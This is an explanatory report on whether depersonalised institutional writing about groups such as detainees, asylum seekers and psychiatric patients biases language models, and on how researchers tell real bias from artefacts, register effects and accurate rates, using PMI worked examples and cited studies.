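# How institutional writing about marginalised groups can bias language models, and how to tell bias from artefact

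## What the question is and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer system that learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. Along with grammar and facts, it learns associations between groups of people and the words that tend to surround them, and some of those associations are stereotypes. Most research on such bias concerns gender and race. Much less concerns people who appear in writing largely because institutions keep records on them, such as prisoners, asylum seekers, psychiatric patients and homeless people. The question is whether the way institutions write about these people biases the models trained on that writing, and how researchers can tell whether an apparent bias is real or an artefact.

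Two sentences about the same man show the contrast. Both are inventions, for illustration only. A case file might read:

> Detainee 4471 was assessed as medium risk and transferred to Unit C pending removal.

His sister might write:

> They moved Samir again on Tuesday. He rang me from the corridor to ask if our mother was eating.

Neither sentence is false or insulting, but the case file leaves out who assessed the man and who moved him, and describes him as a number with a risk level. *Depersonalised text* presents people as cases, numbers or objects of action rather than as individuals who act and feel. *Institutional text* is whatever courts, hospitals, agencies, police, parliaments and similar bodies write in the course of their work. The two overlap only partly, since a judgment may quote an applicant at length and a newspaper can reduce people to numbers. A *marginalised group* is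 one with little power over how others describe it, which covers racial minorities and disabled people as well as detainees.

A less obvious difference is that the word "detainee" occurs only in the case file, since the sister can write "Samir". A program that counts which words appear near each other would therefore link "detainee" with "risk", "transferred" and "removal", and link the phone call with a first name. Adding more letters like hers would do little to change the words linked with "detainee".

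### From text to internal vectors

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. After "The detainee was", a model might assign a high probability to "transferred" and a very low one to "delighted". In training, an algorithm compares the model's prediction with the actual next token in the document, then adjusts the model's weights (the strengths of the connections between its processing units) to make that token more probable next time. The model learns which words go with "detainee" only because this improves its predictions.

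A language model represents a word or passage as a list of numbers, called an *internal vector*. Older systems such as word2vec gave each word one fixed vector, a *word embedding*, regardless of the sentence. Modern models start with a fixed vector for each token, which successive layers revise using the surrounding text, so "cell" gets different vectors in a prison report and a biology textbook. A vector computed in context is called a *hidden state*. In both kinds of system, words that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar vectors. Van der Wal (2026) explains in *Taking a Step Back*, a doctoral thesis on measuring bias in language models, that the relations between these vectors reflect social stereotypes from the training text as well as ordinary meaning.

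Developers train a model in two main stages (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). In *pre-training*, the model processes billions or trillions of examples and becomes a "base model", which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any task. In *post-training*, developers refine it, for instance by training it on chosen examples or by rewarding the answers that people prefer. Pre-training is where a model learns most of what it absorbs about how documents describe people, and much of the effort to make it behave well comes later, in post-training.

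Post-training may do little to undo bias learned in pre-training. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scored more than 780 snapshots saved during the training of language models, using pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they fit a stereotype ("Italy is known for being full of lazy people", against "diligent people"). In OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose developers publish its training data and snapshots, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply within roughly the first 7% of pre-training, then levelled off, and post-training changed it only slightly. The models studied were small, with at most 13 billion parameters, and the sentences covered familiar categories such as gender, race and religion. If the pattern also holds for detainees, any bias from case files would appear early in pre-training and mostly remain after post-training.

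### Two distinctions: what the harm is, and where to look for it

An algorithm that moves psychiatric patients down a waiting list causes an *allocational harm*, an unfair distribution of resources or opportunities. A model that makes the patient dangerous whenever someone asks for a story about a psychiatric ward shows *representational bias*, a systematic skew in how a model represents a group, even though no particular person is deprived of anything. Van der Wal argues that the effects of this bias are cumulative, so a pattern repeated over millions of conversations can change what seems normal or credible, though a single output does not. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that skewed representations can also affect allocation, since they may lead a model to encode assumptions about who deserves a service.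 Researchers disagree about when a skewed representation is a harm in itself.

*Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, a survey by Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024), divides representational harms into seven types, two of which matter here. *Stereotyping* means negative and generally fixed abstractions about a labelled group, such as linking "Muslim" with "terrorist". *Misrepresentation* means generalising to a whole group from an incomplete or unrepresentative sample of it. Misrepresentation may be the better term for the problem with institutional text, although discussion of such text tends to use the word "stereotype". A person enters a case file at arrest, eviction or breakdown. If a model's only training text about psychiatric patients were admission notes, it would have an unrepresentative sample of their lives even if every note were fair.

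The other distinction is between measuring bias in a model's outputs and measuring it in the model's internal vectors. *Output bias* is a skew in a model's answers or decisions, and anyone who can send the model questions can test for it. For internal measurement, a researcher can check whether the vectors for one group lie closer to those for a set of words than another group's do (an *association test*), or train a small classifier (a *probe*) to predict a property, such as a patient's race, from the vectors. Internal measurement is useful because post-training can suppress certain answers without removing the association behind them, and van der Wal notes that adversarial prompts can still draw out suppressed behaviour.

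According to the same thesis, a probe may find gender information in a hidden state even when that information plays no part in producing biased answers, and it may miss information that is spread too widely for the probe to detect. An internal measurement is therefore evidence of what a model has stored, but showing whether the model uses that information takes further work.

### Four explanations for one finding

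Suppose a researcher finds that a language model's internal vector for "asylum seeker" lies closer to "processing", "risk" and "threat" than its vector for "tourist" does. The model may be prejudiced against asylum seekers, but the result could also be a measurement artefact, a register effect or an accurate reflection of a real-world rate.

A *measurement artefact* is a bias score that comes from the measuring method or from word frequency, with no corresponding association in the text. *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (2022) gives an example. Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues used 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas to measure how much closer Black names lay to unpleasant words than white names did in each area. The scores correlated with the results of psychological tests of implicit racial bias in the same areas (0.23), and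 the association barely changed after they controlled for poverty, education, population and region (0.22). When they instead controlled only for the share of Black names among all the names the test used, the association fell to 0.06 and lost statistical significance. The associations with four other measures of racial animus or segregation also lost significance. Word embeddings tend to place rare words near negative ones, so Black names looked unpleasant wherever few Black people lived. An earlier warning sign was that three of the five correlations ran in the wrong direction, with areas of higher racial resentment showing lower bias scores.

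"Asylum seeker" is presumably much rarer than "tourist" in most collections of text, so an effect of word frequency could be mistaken for bias here too. It is less clear how far this problem extends to hidden states in modern models, since van Loon and colleagues tested only word2vec.

A *register* is the style and vocabulary typical of one kind of document, such as a case file or a personal letter. In a *register effect*, the association really is in the text, but it comes from the kind of document rather than from anything the writers said about this group in particular. If asylum seekers appear mostly in case files, they will become associated with "processing" and "pending", as would people applying for planning permission. A register effect ought to show up for anyone officials write about in the same way, powerful or not, so comparing groups could help identify one. It seems a natural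 explanation for the bureaucratic words. It is a weaker explanation for "threat", although risk assessment has its own register, in which words about danger are routine.

There is decent evidence that the register of training text affects language models. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) trained separate 1.71-billion-parameter models, each on web text of a single register. The model trained on how-to instructions excelled at physical reasoning but barely beat chance on world knowledge. Training on narrative text improved results on questions about social situations and worsened them on science. However, none of the training sets consisted of case files or rulings, and the tests measured ability, not attitudes to groups. The study makes it plausible that register also affects models' attitudes to marginalised groups, but does not show this for any group.

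The association might also be an accurate reflection of the world. Detainees, for example, are in custody by definition, so a model that failed to connect the two words would be worse at English. Other associations are claims about rates, which statistics could in principle confirm or refute. *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings* (2019) quotes the finding of Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan that text holds "recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases". This often-repeated phrase causes confusion, because an accurate imprint of a bias is evidence about the people who wrote the text, not evidence that the rate they had in mind is correct. Van der Wal similarly answers the claim that models merely mirror reality by pointing out that training data over-represent some voices and contexts. In institutional text, for example, a file full of risk scores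 records what assessors thought of people, which may not match what those people went on to do.

Even a correct belief about rates does not determine how a model will treat people. For each scenario, *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) pairs a descriptive verdict on how groups differ with a normative verdict on how they ought to be treated. In 36% of scenarios, the model Qwen3-32B treated the groups as equal in one verdict and unequal in the other. In 21% it distinguished the groups when describing them but not when judging what should happen, and in the other 15% it did the reverse. A test that asks for only one verdict would miss these differences.

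That leaves a *stereotype about the group*, meaning a negative generalisation about these people in particular that frequency, document type or real rates cannot fully explain. The best-known example comes from Abid, Farooqi and Zou, who gave GPT-3 the opening "Two Muslims walked into a" and often got violent completions, which are hard to attribute to institutional paperwork.

These explanations can all be partly true of the same score. Register and stereotype are especially hard to separate, because official prose can itself contain stereotypes. In *The "10th Juror"*, Miao, Wang and colleagues (2026) work with 3,747 sentences from Dutch government documents that experts had labelled as biased or not. They argue that bias in such writing appears in framing, presupposition or uneven standards of responsibility, and seldom as open abuse. The same phrase can be harmless in a description of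 procedure and discriminatory when it assigns risk or incompetence to a group. A count of *co-occurrence*, meaning how often two words appear near each other, would treat both uses alike.

### How much direct evidence there is

The most direct way to answer the question would be to write up the same facts about one group twice, once as case files and once as personal accounts, train two otherwise identical models, one on each version, and compare what they learn about the group. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. There is little direct evidence on depersonalised institutional text, and claims that it biases language models are mostly inference for now.

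Some existing work comes close to this question. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026), on language models in policing, warns that a model may repeat victim-blaming language if its training text or officers' statements contain it. The warning is sensible, but the paper does not test it. Karr, Herbst and colleagues (2025), in *Not in My Backyard*, assembled about 50,000 texts on homelessness from Reddit, X, news reports and council meetings, and tested how well models could label the bias in them. The models over-applied the label for "not in my backyard" opposition by 11.5 percentage points, partly because they treated housing vocabulary as a sign of hostility, even in texts that supported services for homeless people. This shows that models can misread the text they are given, but not where they learned to make that mistake.

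The remaining evidence is indirect, and there are several kinds:

- Studies of institutional documents show how officials describe people, but not what a model takes from the descriptions.
- Audits of training collections show whose writing gets in, which matters because a case file that no model ever sees cannot bias one.
- Training experiments vary the data or follow a model as it learns, mostly with gender, race or religion as the test case.
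- Measurements of internal vectors, and experiments that alter them, can show what a model has stored and whether it affects the output. They rarely identify the documents responsible.

Among the training experiments, Yahia and colleagues come closest to linking text with bias. They counted words in samples of two models' training data and measured association by pointwise mutual information, which compares how often words occur together with how often they would by chance. Where the stereotyped wording had the stronger association, the model also tended to prefer the stereotype. This correlation was absent before training began and consistently significant from step 2,000 onwards. It does not show that the text caused the preference, and because the counts pool all the sampled text, a link from court rulings would look the same as one from a web forum.

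## How word counts become positions inside a model

Yahia and colleagues measured association in training text by *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) because raw counts are not much use: "the" occurs near everything. The formula for PMI is:

> PMI(w, c) = log₂ [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ]

P(w) is the share of text windows that contain the word w, where a window is a short run of consecutive words. P(c) is the same share for the word c, and P(w, c) is the share of windows that contain both. A PMI of 0 means the words occur together as often as chance predicts, and a negative PMI means they occur together less often. With base-2 logarithms, PMI is measured in bits and each additional bit represents a doubling, so words with a PMI of 3 bits occur together eight times as often as chance predicts.

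### A worked example: "detainee" and "resident"

PMI measures association across a whole collection of text, whatever kinds of document it contains. Suppose, for example, that a collection has 1,000,000 windows, of which 100,000 come from institutional text. "Processed" appears in 5% of the institutional windows and 0.2% of the others, which makes 6,800 windows, or 0.68% of the total. "Detainee" and "resident" appear in 1,000 windows each, but 900 of the windows containing "detainee" are institutional, compared with 100 of those containing "resident".

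Now suppose that mentioning a detainee makes a window no more or less likely to contain "processed", within either institutional or ordinary text. On average, 45.2 of the 1,000 "detainee" windows will then contain "processed" (5% of the 900 institutional windows plus 0.2% of the 100 ordinary ones). That is 4.52%, or 6.65 times the overall rate, which gives a PMI of 2.73 bits. For "resident", the average is 6.8 windows, which matches the overall rate, so the PMI is 0.

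A real link between detainees and processing would add to this. Suppose 10% of the institutional "detainee" windows contain "processed", while the rate for all institutional text stays at 5%.

| Case | Windows with "processed", per 1,000 | PMI in all text | PMI within institutional text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "resident" | 6.8 | 0 | 0 |
| "detainee", no link of its own | 45.2 | 2.73 bits | 0 |
| "detainee", with a link of its own | 90.2 | 3.73 bits | 1 bit |

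In the last case, a researcher who had only the pooled counts would find a very strong association, but nearly three quarters of it would come from the kind of document "detainee" appears in. The remaining one bit, which is the association within institutional text, is the only part specific to detainees.

Even that bit does not prove a stereotype, because "institutional" is a broad label that covers both planning decisions and detention reviews. If "processed" appears in 10% of all windows in detention reviews, whoever they concern, and all 900 institutional "detainee" windows come from such reviews, then the bit disappears when the researcher counts detention reviews separately. The share of an association that counts as a register effect therefore depends on how finely the researcher divides the registers.

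The skew also works in the other direction. If a word such as "rang" occurs only in ordinary text and has no special link to either noun, its PMI with "detainee" is −3.17 bits, while its PMI with "resident" is still 0. A model that learned from these counts would associate detainees with official vocabulary and dissociate them from the vocabulary of phone calls, even if the text contained no hostile sentences.

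### From a table of counts to vectors

PMI is a property of text, and it is not obvious that a model's internal vectors should be related to it. *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014), the classic paper on this question, analyses the main training method in word2vec.

The method gives every word two vectors, one for when it is the word in focus and one for when it is part of another word's context. As the program moves through the text, it takes each pair of neighbouring words and adjusts their vectors to raise the *dot product* (the sum of the products of their matching numbers, which is large when two vectors point the same way). It then draws k context words at random and lowers the dot product for those. Over a whole collection, the upward pull on a pair is proportional to how often the two words really occur together. The downward pull is proportional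 to k times how often they would by chance. Levy and Goldberg worked out where the two pulls balance:

> w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

Training the program amounts to factorising a table of PMI values, although nobody gives it one. Factorising means splitting a huge table, with a row for every word and a column for every context word, into two much narrower tables of vectors. Training uses natural logarithms, so the 2.73 bits of the example become 1.89. With k = 5, the dot product with "processed" should settle at 0.28 for "detainee" and −1.61 for "resident". Training subtracts the same log k from every pair's PMI, so the vectors preserve the gap of 1.89 between the two words in the text.

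This also explains why words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. If two words have the same PMI with every context word, their vectors must have the same dot product with every context vector. Provided the context vectors point in enough different directions, only one vector can meet those conditions, so the two words must share it. Two words can therefore have similar vectors without ever occurring in the same window. For words that are similar but not identical in their PMI, Levy and Goldberg remarked that they knew of no formal proof that the method aligns the vectors.

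The equation holds exactly only if the vectors are long enough for every dot product to be set independently, and in practice they are far too short. Levy and Goldberg's experiments on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia used a vocabulary of 189,533 words and vectors of at most 1,000 numbers. With 1,000 numbers, training fell 6–7% short of the best possible score on its objective, and with 100 the shortfall reached 39% in one setting. When the vectors cannot fit the whole table, the method fits frequent pairs more closely than infrequent ones, which is one reason to be wary of bias scores for rarely mentioned groups.

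More recent work examines what short vectors keep and lose. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) replaced word2vec's objective with a simpler approximation, which let them solve exactly for how the vectors change during training and where they end up. Their proofs cover only the simpler version, but in experiments the two versions trained and performed very similarly.

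In their solution, the table of word associations is a sum of patterns, called eigenvectors, each weighted by its strength. Each pattern gives every word one number. A pattern for sport might give high numbers to "goal" and "referee" and numbers near zero to "mortgage". According to Karkada and colleagues (2025), the model learns these patterns one at a time until it reaches its capacity. When they trained on Wikipedia, each of the strongest patterns corresponded to a recognisable topic.

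Each entry in this version's table is the difference between the actual and chance rates of co-occurrence, divided by the average of the two. This is close to PMI for weak associations but always stays between −2 and 2. For "detainee" and "processed", the register alone gives an entry of 1.48, and the real link, which doubles the rate of co-occurrence, raises it to 1.72. Without the register effect, the same doubling would give an entry of 0.67. On these invented figures, a strong register effect takes up most of the scale and makes a real association look smaller than it is.

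### Words as bundles of attributes

The vectors come from patterns in the table, and these patterns tend to be meaningful. The best-known sign of this is that the vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) explains why such analogies arise, using a deliberately simple model of language.

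In this model, each word is a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not, feminine or masculine, singular or plural. Each attribute multiplies the chance that two words occur together by some factor. In the simplest case, that factor is 1 + s when the words match on the attribute and 1 − s when they differ, where s is the attribute's strength. If s is 0.5 for each of three attributes, two words that match on all three occur together 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4 times as often as chance predicts.

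PMI is a logarithm, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. If a and b are the two words' values on an attribute, coded as +1 for yes and −1 for no, then the attribute's contribution to their PMI is a constant plus β × a × b, where β depends only on s. The PMI of two words is therefore a constant plus a sum with one term per attribute:

> PMI(w, c) = constant + β₁a₁b₁ + β₂a₂b₂ + …

Apart from the constant, this is a dot product. A word's vector is its list of attributes with each entry rescaled, so each attribute has its own direction in the vector space. "King" and "queen" differ in one attribute, and "man" and "woman" differ in the same one, so the step from "king" to "queen" is the same as the step from "man" to "woman".

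Korchinski and colleagues prove that analogies hold exactly in this model, however strong or weak the attributes are, as long as the vectors have enough dimensions to represent them all. The result depends on taking the logarithm of the ratios, because a table of the plain ratios also contains patterns for combinations of attributes, which spoil the analogies as the vectors gain dimensions. Real text fits the model only approximately. On co-occurrence counts from Wikipedia and a standard set of 19,544 analogies, the logarithmic table did better than the plain one, as the theory predicts, but neither was perfect.

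The structure also survives heavy damage. In a simulated language with 12 attributes, Korchinski and colleagues added noise and deleted 85% of the words, which removes more than 97% of the table, and the analogies still worked. They also blanked out the entries for the pairs in the analogies, such as "king" with "queen", in both the simulated table and the one from Wikipedia. Accuracy hardly fell, because the rest of the vocabulary carries the same attribute.

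The model does not handle words with several meanings, such as "bank", or attributes nested inside one another, and its authors acknowledge both limitations. It also assumes that attributes act independently, which is the assumption that matters most for marginalised groups. This seems reasonable for "plural" and "royal", but less convincing for "is a detainee" and "appears in official documents", since a person becomes a detainee through a written official decision.

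### Register as one more attribute

None of this work considers register, so applying it to case files is an inference. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) comes closest in the literature, with its treatment of seasons. In its model, "ski" and "December" often occur together because both are more common in text about winter. Within any one season they occur independently, but averaging over the year is enough to produce a positive PMI.

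Replace the season with the kind of document and this becomes the situation of "detainee" and "processed". With only two kinds of document the algebra is short. Let a word's *lean* be its rate in institutional text divided by its rate in all text, minus 1. "Detainee" appears in 0.9% of institutional windows and 0.1% of all windows, so its lean is 8. The lean of "processed" is 6.35 and that of "resident" is 0. If words are independent of each other within each kind of document, then

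> P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) = 1 + lean(w) × lean(c) / 9

where 9 is the ratio of ordinary to institutional windows. For "detainee" and "processed" this gives 1 + 8 × 6.35 / 9 = 6.65, the same figure that came from counting windows. The formula needs only one number per word, so in the table of ratios register adds exactly one pattern, and each word's place along that direction is its lean. (Taking logarithms bends this somewhat when the leans are large.) Register would behave like one of Korchinski and colleagues' attributes, except that it is a matter of degree.

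Unrelated groups would therefore end up close together. If "applicant", meaning someone applying to build a garage, had the same 900 institutional and 100 ordinary windows, its lean would also be 8. It would have the same PMI with "processed" as "detainee" does, and "applicant" and "detainee" would have a PMI of 3.02 bits with each other, although there is no reason to discuss them together.

Deleting particular word pairs would probably not help. Karkada and colleagues (2026) tested this with the months, whose vectors form a circle in calendar order. They erased every association between months from a table based on Wikipedia, and the vectors still formed the circle. When they cut the vocabulary to the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, the months still came out in order, but they did not when number words replaced the seasonal ones. By the same reasoning, a developer who removed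 every window containing both "detainee" and "processed" would leave "detainee" more or less where it was, because it would still appear with "pending", "transferred" and hundreds of other official words.

Changing the mix of documents should work better, but only if the new documents use the word "detainee", which the letter from Samir's sister does not. With the invented figures, bringing the word's lean down to zero would take roughly 8,000 more ordinary windows that mention a "detainee".

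Subtracting the register direction from the vectors might be an easier remedy, but it would probably also remove part of the meaning of a word like "detainee". Karkada and colleagues (2026) show that when season and yes-or-no attributes affect co-occurrence independently, they occupy perpendicular sets of directions, so removing one leaves the other alone. Their proof assumes that the vocabulary has a word for every combination of season and attributes. The names of marginalised groups don't meet that assumption, since no everyday word means the same as "detainee" without the official register.

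There is little evidence that register works this way. A model does learn topic-level patterns from Wikipedia, which is encouraging because register, like topic, affects many words at once. But Wikipedia consists almost entirely of encyclopaedia articles, so it is a poor place to look for differences between registers. A small observation in the 2026 paper is more relevant. The vectors for historical years should form a smooth curve, and they mostly do, but the curve has kinks at the two world wars, which the paper attributes to the large number of articles about them. In that case, heavy documentation of one subject visibly affected the vectors.

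### How far this carries over to large language models

All these proofs concern models that give each word a single fixed vector. For large language models there are only observations. Karkada and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and recorded its hidden states. The months formed a circle and the years a rippled curve, much as the theory predicts from co-occurrence counts. The same paper cites earlier studies which found that language models learn associations between pairs of words before anything more complicated. That would fit the early rise in stereotyped preferences that Yahia and colleagues saw during pre-training.

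Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, did something similar for nested categories, such as owl, bird and animal. They assumed that words co-occur less the further apart they are on a tree of concepts. They proved that, for perfectly regular trees, the strongest patterns then separate the broad branches (plants from animals) before the finer ones (birds from fish). They tested trees of 15 words, comparing the predicted patterns with word2vec-style vectors and with the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score possible next tokens. Both matched the prediction far better than they did after the researchers shuffled the words.

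Researchers disagree about what such regular geometry means. Park and colleagues had noticed that the direction separating birds from other animals is nearly perpendicular to the direction for animals in general. They attributed this to its usefulness, since it lets a model change which animal it is writing about without changing whether it is writing about an animal. Nava and Wyart reproduced the pattern without a language model, using only a formula for co-occurrence. If they are right, a clean direction for a concept, including one that separates detainees from everyone else, may be only a by-product of word counts.

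There are good reasons not to treat a large model as a big version of word2vec. Count-based theories need the same context to appear repeatedly with different continuations. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) points out that long contexts almost never do. If every context has exactly one continuation, an established theory predicts that training will eventually push contexts with different continuations equally far apart, regardless of meaning.

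Researchers trained small transformers (the type of network behind modern language models) on artificial languages. One language had 800 examples, each a colour and a shape with a single correct label such as "red circle". After 30 passes through the data, the largest model's vectors clustered by shared colour and shape, although nothing in the labels connected a red circle with a red square. After 10,000 passes, this structure had weakened and the vectors were moving towards equal spacing.

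So similar vectors can arise without the overlap that count-based theories depend on. Models trained on case files may therefore form associations that simple counts would not predict, and PMI may be an incomplete guide to them. It is unclear how much the later fading matters, because developers do not train large models by repeating 800 examples 10,000 times.

*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) offers a theoretical account of how concepts emerge in a simplified model trained to predict the next token. In this account, concepts emerge as the main patterns in the statistics of the training data, much as they do in word2vec. The simplification is large. Zhao and colleagues note that models of this type ignore the structure of the input by design, so they cannot represent similarities in wording between contexts.

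Context is probably the biggest difference between word2vec and a large language model. Word2vec has one vector for "May", and the word's other meaning pulls it off the circle of months. Gemma 2 2B shows the same distortion when the prompt is only the name of a month. When the prompt begins with "The month of the year is", the distortion fades over the model's layers. A large model can therefore use context to move a word away from the position its overall counts would give it.

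In the invented figures, nine in ten "detainee" windows are institutional, so a perfect predictor that saw only that word would treat an official document as very likely and give "processed" its pooled rate of 4.52%. If the opening lines showed that the text was a personal letter, the rate would drop to 0.2%, the same as for "resident". In a case file, both words would get 5% if detainees had no separate link with processing, and "detainee" would get 10% if they did. If a model used context this well, the register effect would show up mainly when the prompt gave no clue about the kind of document, and a difference that persisted between two groups in the same kind of document would need another explanation. Whether real models come close to this has to be tested.

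## How institutional documents write about people

The worked example with "detainee" and "processed" covered only vocabulary. Depersonalised text also has typical grammatical patterns in whether people appear in a sentence, what they do there and what the writer calls them. These patterns partly determine which words appear near a group's name, and so what a model can learn about the group.

### The grammar of depersonalisation

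Van Leeuwen's 1996 book chapter *The representation of social actors* gives a widely used description of the ways English can refer to people. Four of its categories matter most here. The examples are invented.

| What the writer does | Technical term | Example | A more personal version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the person a passive role | Passivation | "Staff moved the patient to a secure ward." | "The patient walked to the secure ward with two nurses." |
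| Turns people into numbers | Aggregation | "The borough has 42 rough sleepers." | "Dean and Marie sleep outside the station." |
| Names people by status or function | Functionalisation | "The applicant has two children." | "Samir has two children." |
| Leaves out whoever acted | Suppression | "Her benefits were stopped in March." | "The benefits office stopped her payments in March." |

A person can have a passive role in a sentence with an active verb. In "Staff moved the patient", the patient only undergoes the action. The grammatical subject can also have a passive role. In one newspaper sentence that van Leeuwen discusses, people of Asian descent "received a sudden cold-shoulder from neighbours and co-workers", although the neighbours and co-workers did the snubbing. He therefore defined his categories by their social meaning and then listed the grammar that can express each one. A program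 that counted only passive verbs would miss much depersonalised writing.

Writers can also leave out the person responsible by using a noun such as "removal", "detention" or "assessment", which names an action without having to mention who performed it. Strictly, suppression means that the person responsible appears nowhere in the text. Van Leeuwen calls it *backgrounding* when the reader can find them elsewhere in the text, as when a file has a social worker's name at the top but doesn't mention her in the body. A human reader can connect her to the actions described, but counting words within a short window misses that connection.

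Functionalisation usually names people by something they do, as "interviewer" does, but "detainee" names a person by what someone else did to them, so the passive role is part of the label. A label for an action can also become a label for a kind of person. Van Leeuwen cites Foucault's account of how nineteenth-century sexologists replaced the "sodomite", who had committed an act, with the "homosexual", who was a type of person. "Offender" can arguably mean either someone who has committed an offence or a type of person.

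A single sentence often combines several of these devices. *Representation of immigrants and other social actors in a local Missouri newspaper*, which applies the same categories, quotes the sentence "Six Hispanic males were taken into custody by the ICE" (the US immigration enforcement agency). The reporter described the men by number and category and put them in a passive role, but named the agency. The reporter mentioned the men's ethnicity but not the officers'.

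Van Leeuwen tried out his categories on a 1990 feature about immigration in the *Sydney Morning Herald*. Its author used generic terms in 48% of references to immigrants and 17% of references to the government. The author replaced immigrants with something non-human, such as "levels" or "problems", 18 times, and the government once. Immigrants did almost nothing in the article except immigrate. Van Leeuwen chose this single article as an instance of racist discourse and made no great claims for the statistics.

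### Depersonalised language and hostile language

The note about Detainee 4471 is depersonalised without being hostile. "Samir lied to the tribunal and now he's laughing at us" is hostile, but it presents Samir as an individual who acts and feels. "We must stop the influx" is both depersonalised and hostile.

Hostile writers often give their targets more agency than they really have. Calling people invaders, for example, credits them with an attack. In the Sydney article, Australians felt "besieged" by immigration, which casts the immigrants as attackers. Sympathetic writing can understate people's agency. A charity that appeals for "thousands of displaced people in need of shelter" presents them as a number and doesn't mention anything they do. A researcher who used low agency as a sign of hostility would misclassify both texts.

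### Refugees in newspapers and in UN texts

In *A corpus-based approach to discourses of refugees and asylum seekers*, Baker and McEnery (2005) compared British newspaper texts with texts from the website of UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, all published in 2003. They produced *concordances*, which list every occurrence of a word with the words around it, for "refugee", "asylum seeker" and their plurals, and grouped the lines into recurring patterns. The study was mainly about attitudes and framing, though some of the framings also depersonalise people.

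Newspapers have framed refugees as packages, invaders, pests or water. These framings imply different things about whether refugees have a will and whether they do harm. A package has no will and does no harm by itself, an invader has a hostile purpose, and water can do harm without intent. Of the four, the package framing is closest to the language of a transfer order.

Baker and McEnery also found negative patterns in some of the UNHCR texts, although the agency exists to protect refugees. They took this as a sign of how hard it is to disregard the dominant ways of talking about a subject. The finding suggests that a developer could not avoid the problem simply by choosing text from sympathetic institutions, though it does not mean that the agency was as negative as the newspapers.

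A single word can also convey an attitude. Baker and McEnery compared the words that accompany "failed" and "rejected", and found that they revealed the writers' attitudes. The two words also differ in grammar. A "rejected" asylum seeker implies that an official rejected them, while a "failed" one seems to have fallen short without anyone else's involvement.

Baker, McEnery and Gabrielatos (2007) conducted a much larger study, *Using collocation analysis to reveal the construction of minority groups*, of 175,139 articles published in 15 British newspapers between 1996 and 2005. They looked for words that occurred within five words of a group's name at least eight times as often as chance would predict (a PMI of 3 bits), and also tested for statistical significance. Most of the results reflected passing news. For "asylum seekers", 58.2% of the associated words met the standard in only one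 of the ten years. They therefore focused on words that met it in at least seven years, which left 4.5%.

The surviving words for "asylum seekers" included "accommodation", "granted", "housed", "temporary", "benefits", "claiming" and "entitled". Many of these words are typical of an office that handles claims, yet every article came from a newspaper. Journalists who report on asylum policy presumably pick up the language of the people who run it. If so, removing official documents from a training collection would still leave some official language in it.

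Counting how often a word such as "allowed" appears reveals little about the writer's attitude. A *Times* reporter wrote in 1997 that few refugees had been "allowed to return home", while a *Sun* writer complained in 2005 that "bogus asylum seekers have been allowed to pour into Britain". Both writers left out who did the allowing. Baker and colleagues had to read the surrounding text to tell such uses apart. They concluded that the lasting associations, taken together, presented these groups as a problem.

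That conclusion depends partly on human judgement. In *A useful methodological synergy?*, Baker, Gabrielatos and colleagues (2008) acknowledge that researchers make subjective choices at almost every stage, from selecting texts to setting cut-offs and interpreting the lines. Other readers might draw the boundary between neutral and negative patterns elsewhere.

### What child-welfare case notes contain

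Case notes are much closer to the kind of text this report is about. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (Saxena, Moon and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,391 notes on 462 families from a child-welfare agency in the US Midwest. The families entered the study around May 2019, and the notes end no later than the end of 2021. Caseworkers who help parents regain custody of their children wrote the notes.

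The researchers used a topic model, a program that finds sets of words that tend to appear in the same documents. They steered it by supplying *anchor words*, such as "neglect", "violent" and "drug" for risk, and "attorney", "court" and "voicemail" for procedure. Two more sets covered strengths within families and economic problems such as rent. The program produced 19 topics, which four of the researchers labelled after reading example notes. Eight topics concerned procedure and four concerned risks in the family.

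The main finding was that the child-welfare system itself creates risk for families. Caseworkers help parents but also police them, and parents have little power to refuse assessments or classes. In one case, a parent told a caseworker about a suspected rodent infestation. The caseworker helped by ringing the landlord, but then carried out a home safety assessment. This put the problem permanently on the family's file, so the family looked riskier on paper because the parent had asked for help.

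Saxena and colleagues also tracked how topics rose and fell over time in the families with the most contact. Risks came and went, and caseworkers and parents often resolved them together. A risk in the notes might be just an event worth recording, such as a child being bullied at school. A co-occurrence count would include the alarming word but not how the situation turned out.

The most prominent topic was substance misuse and mental health, but this is weak evidence that caseworkers dwell on drugs and violence. The researchers had supplied all five of the topic's listed keywords as anchor words, and had set the anchoring strength high enough to push the program firmly towards them.

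The study does not measure depersonalised grammar either. Saxena and colleagues write that parents lack agency, by which they mean power over decisions, not a role in a sentence. In the notes they quote, parents often ask, explain and object. One father explains that he felt embarrassed and had not wanted to talk. The caseworker also appears, identified by job title, and the keywords for supervised visits include "kisses" and "burped". A grammatical analysis might not detect these parents' lack of power.

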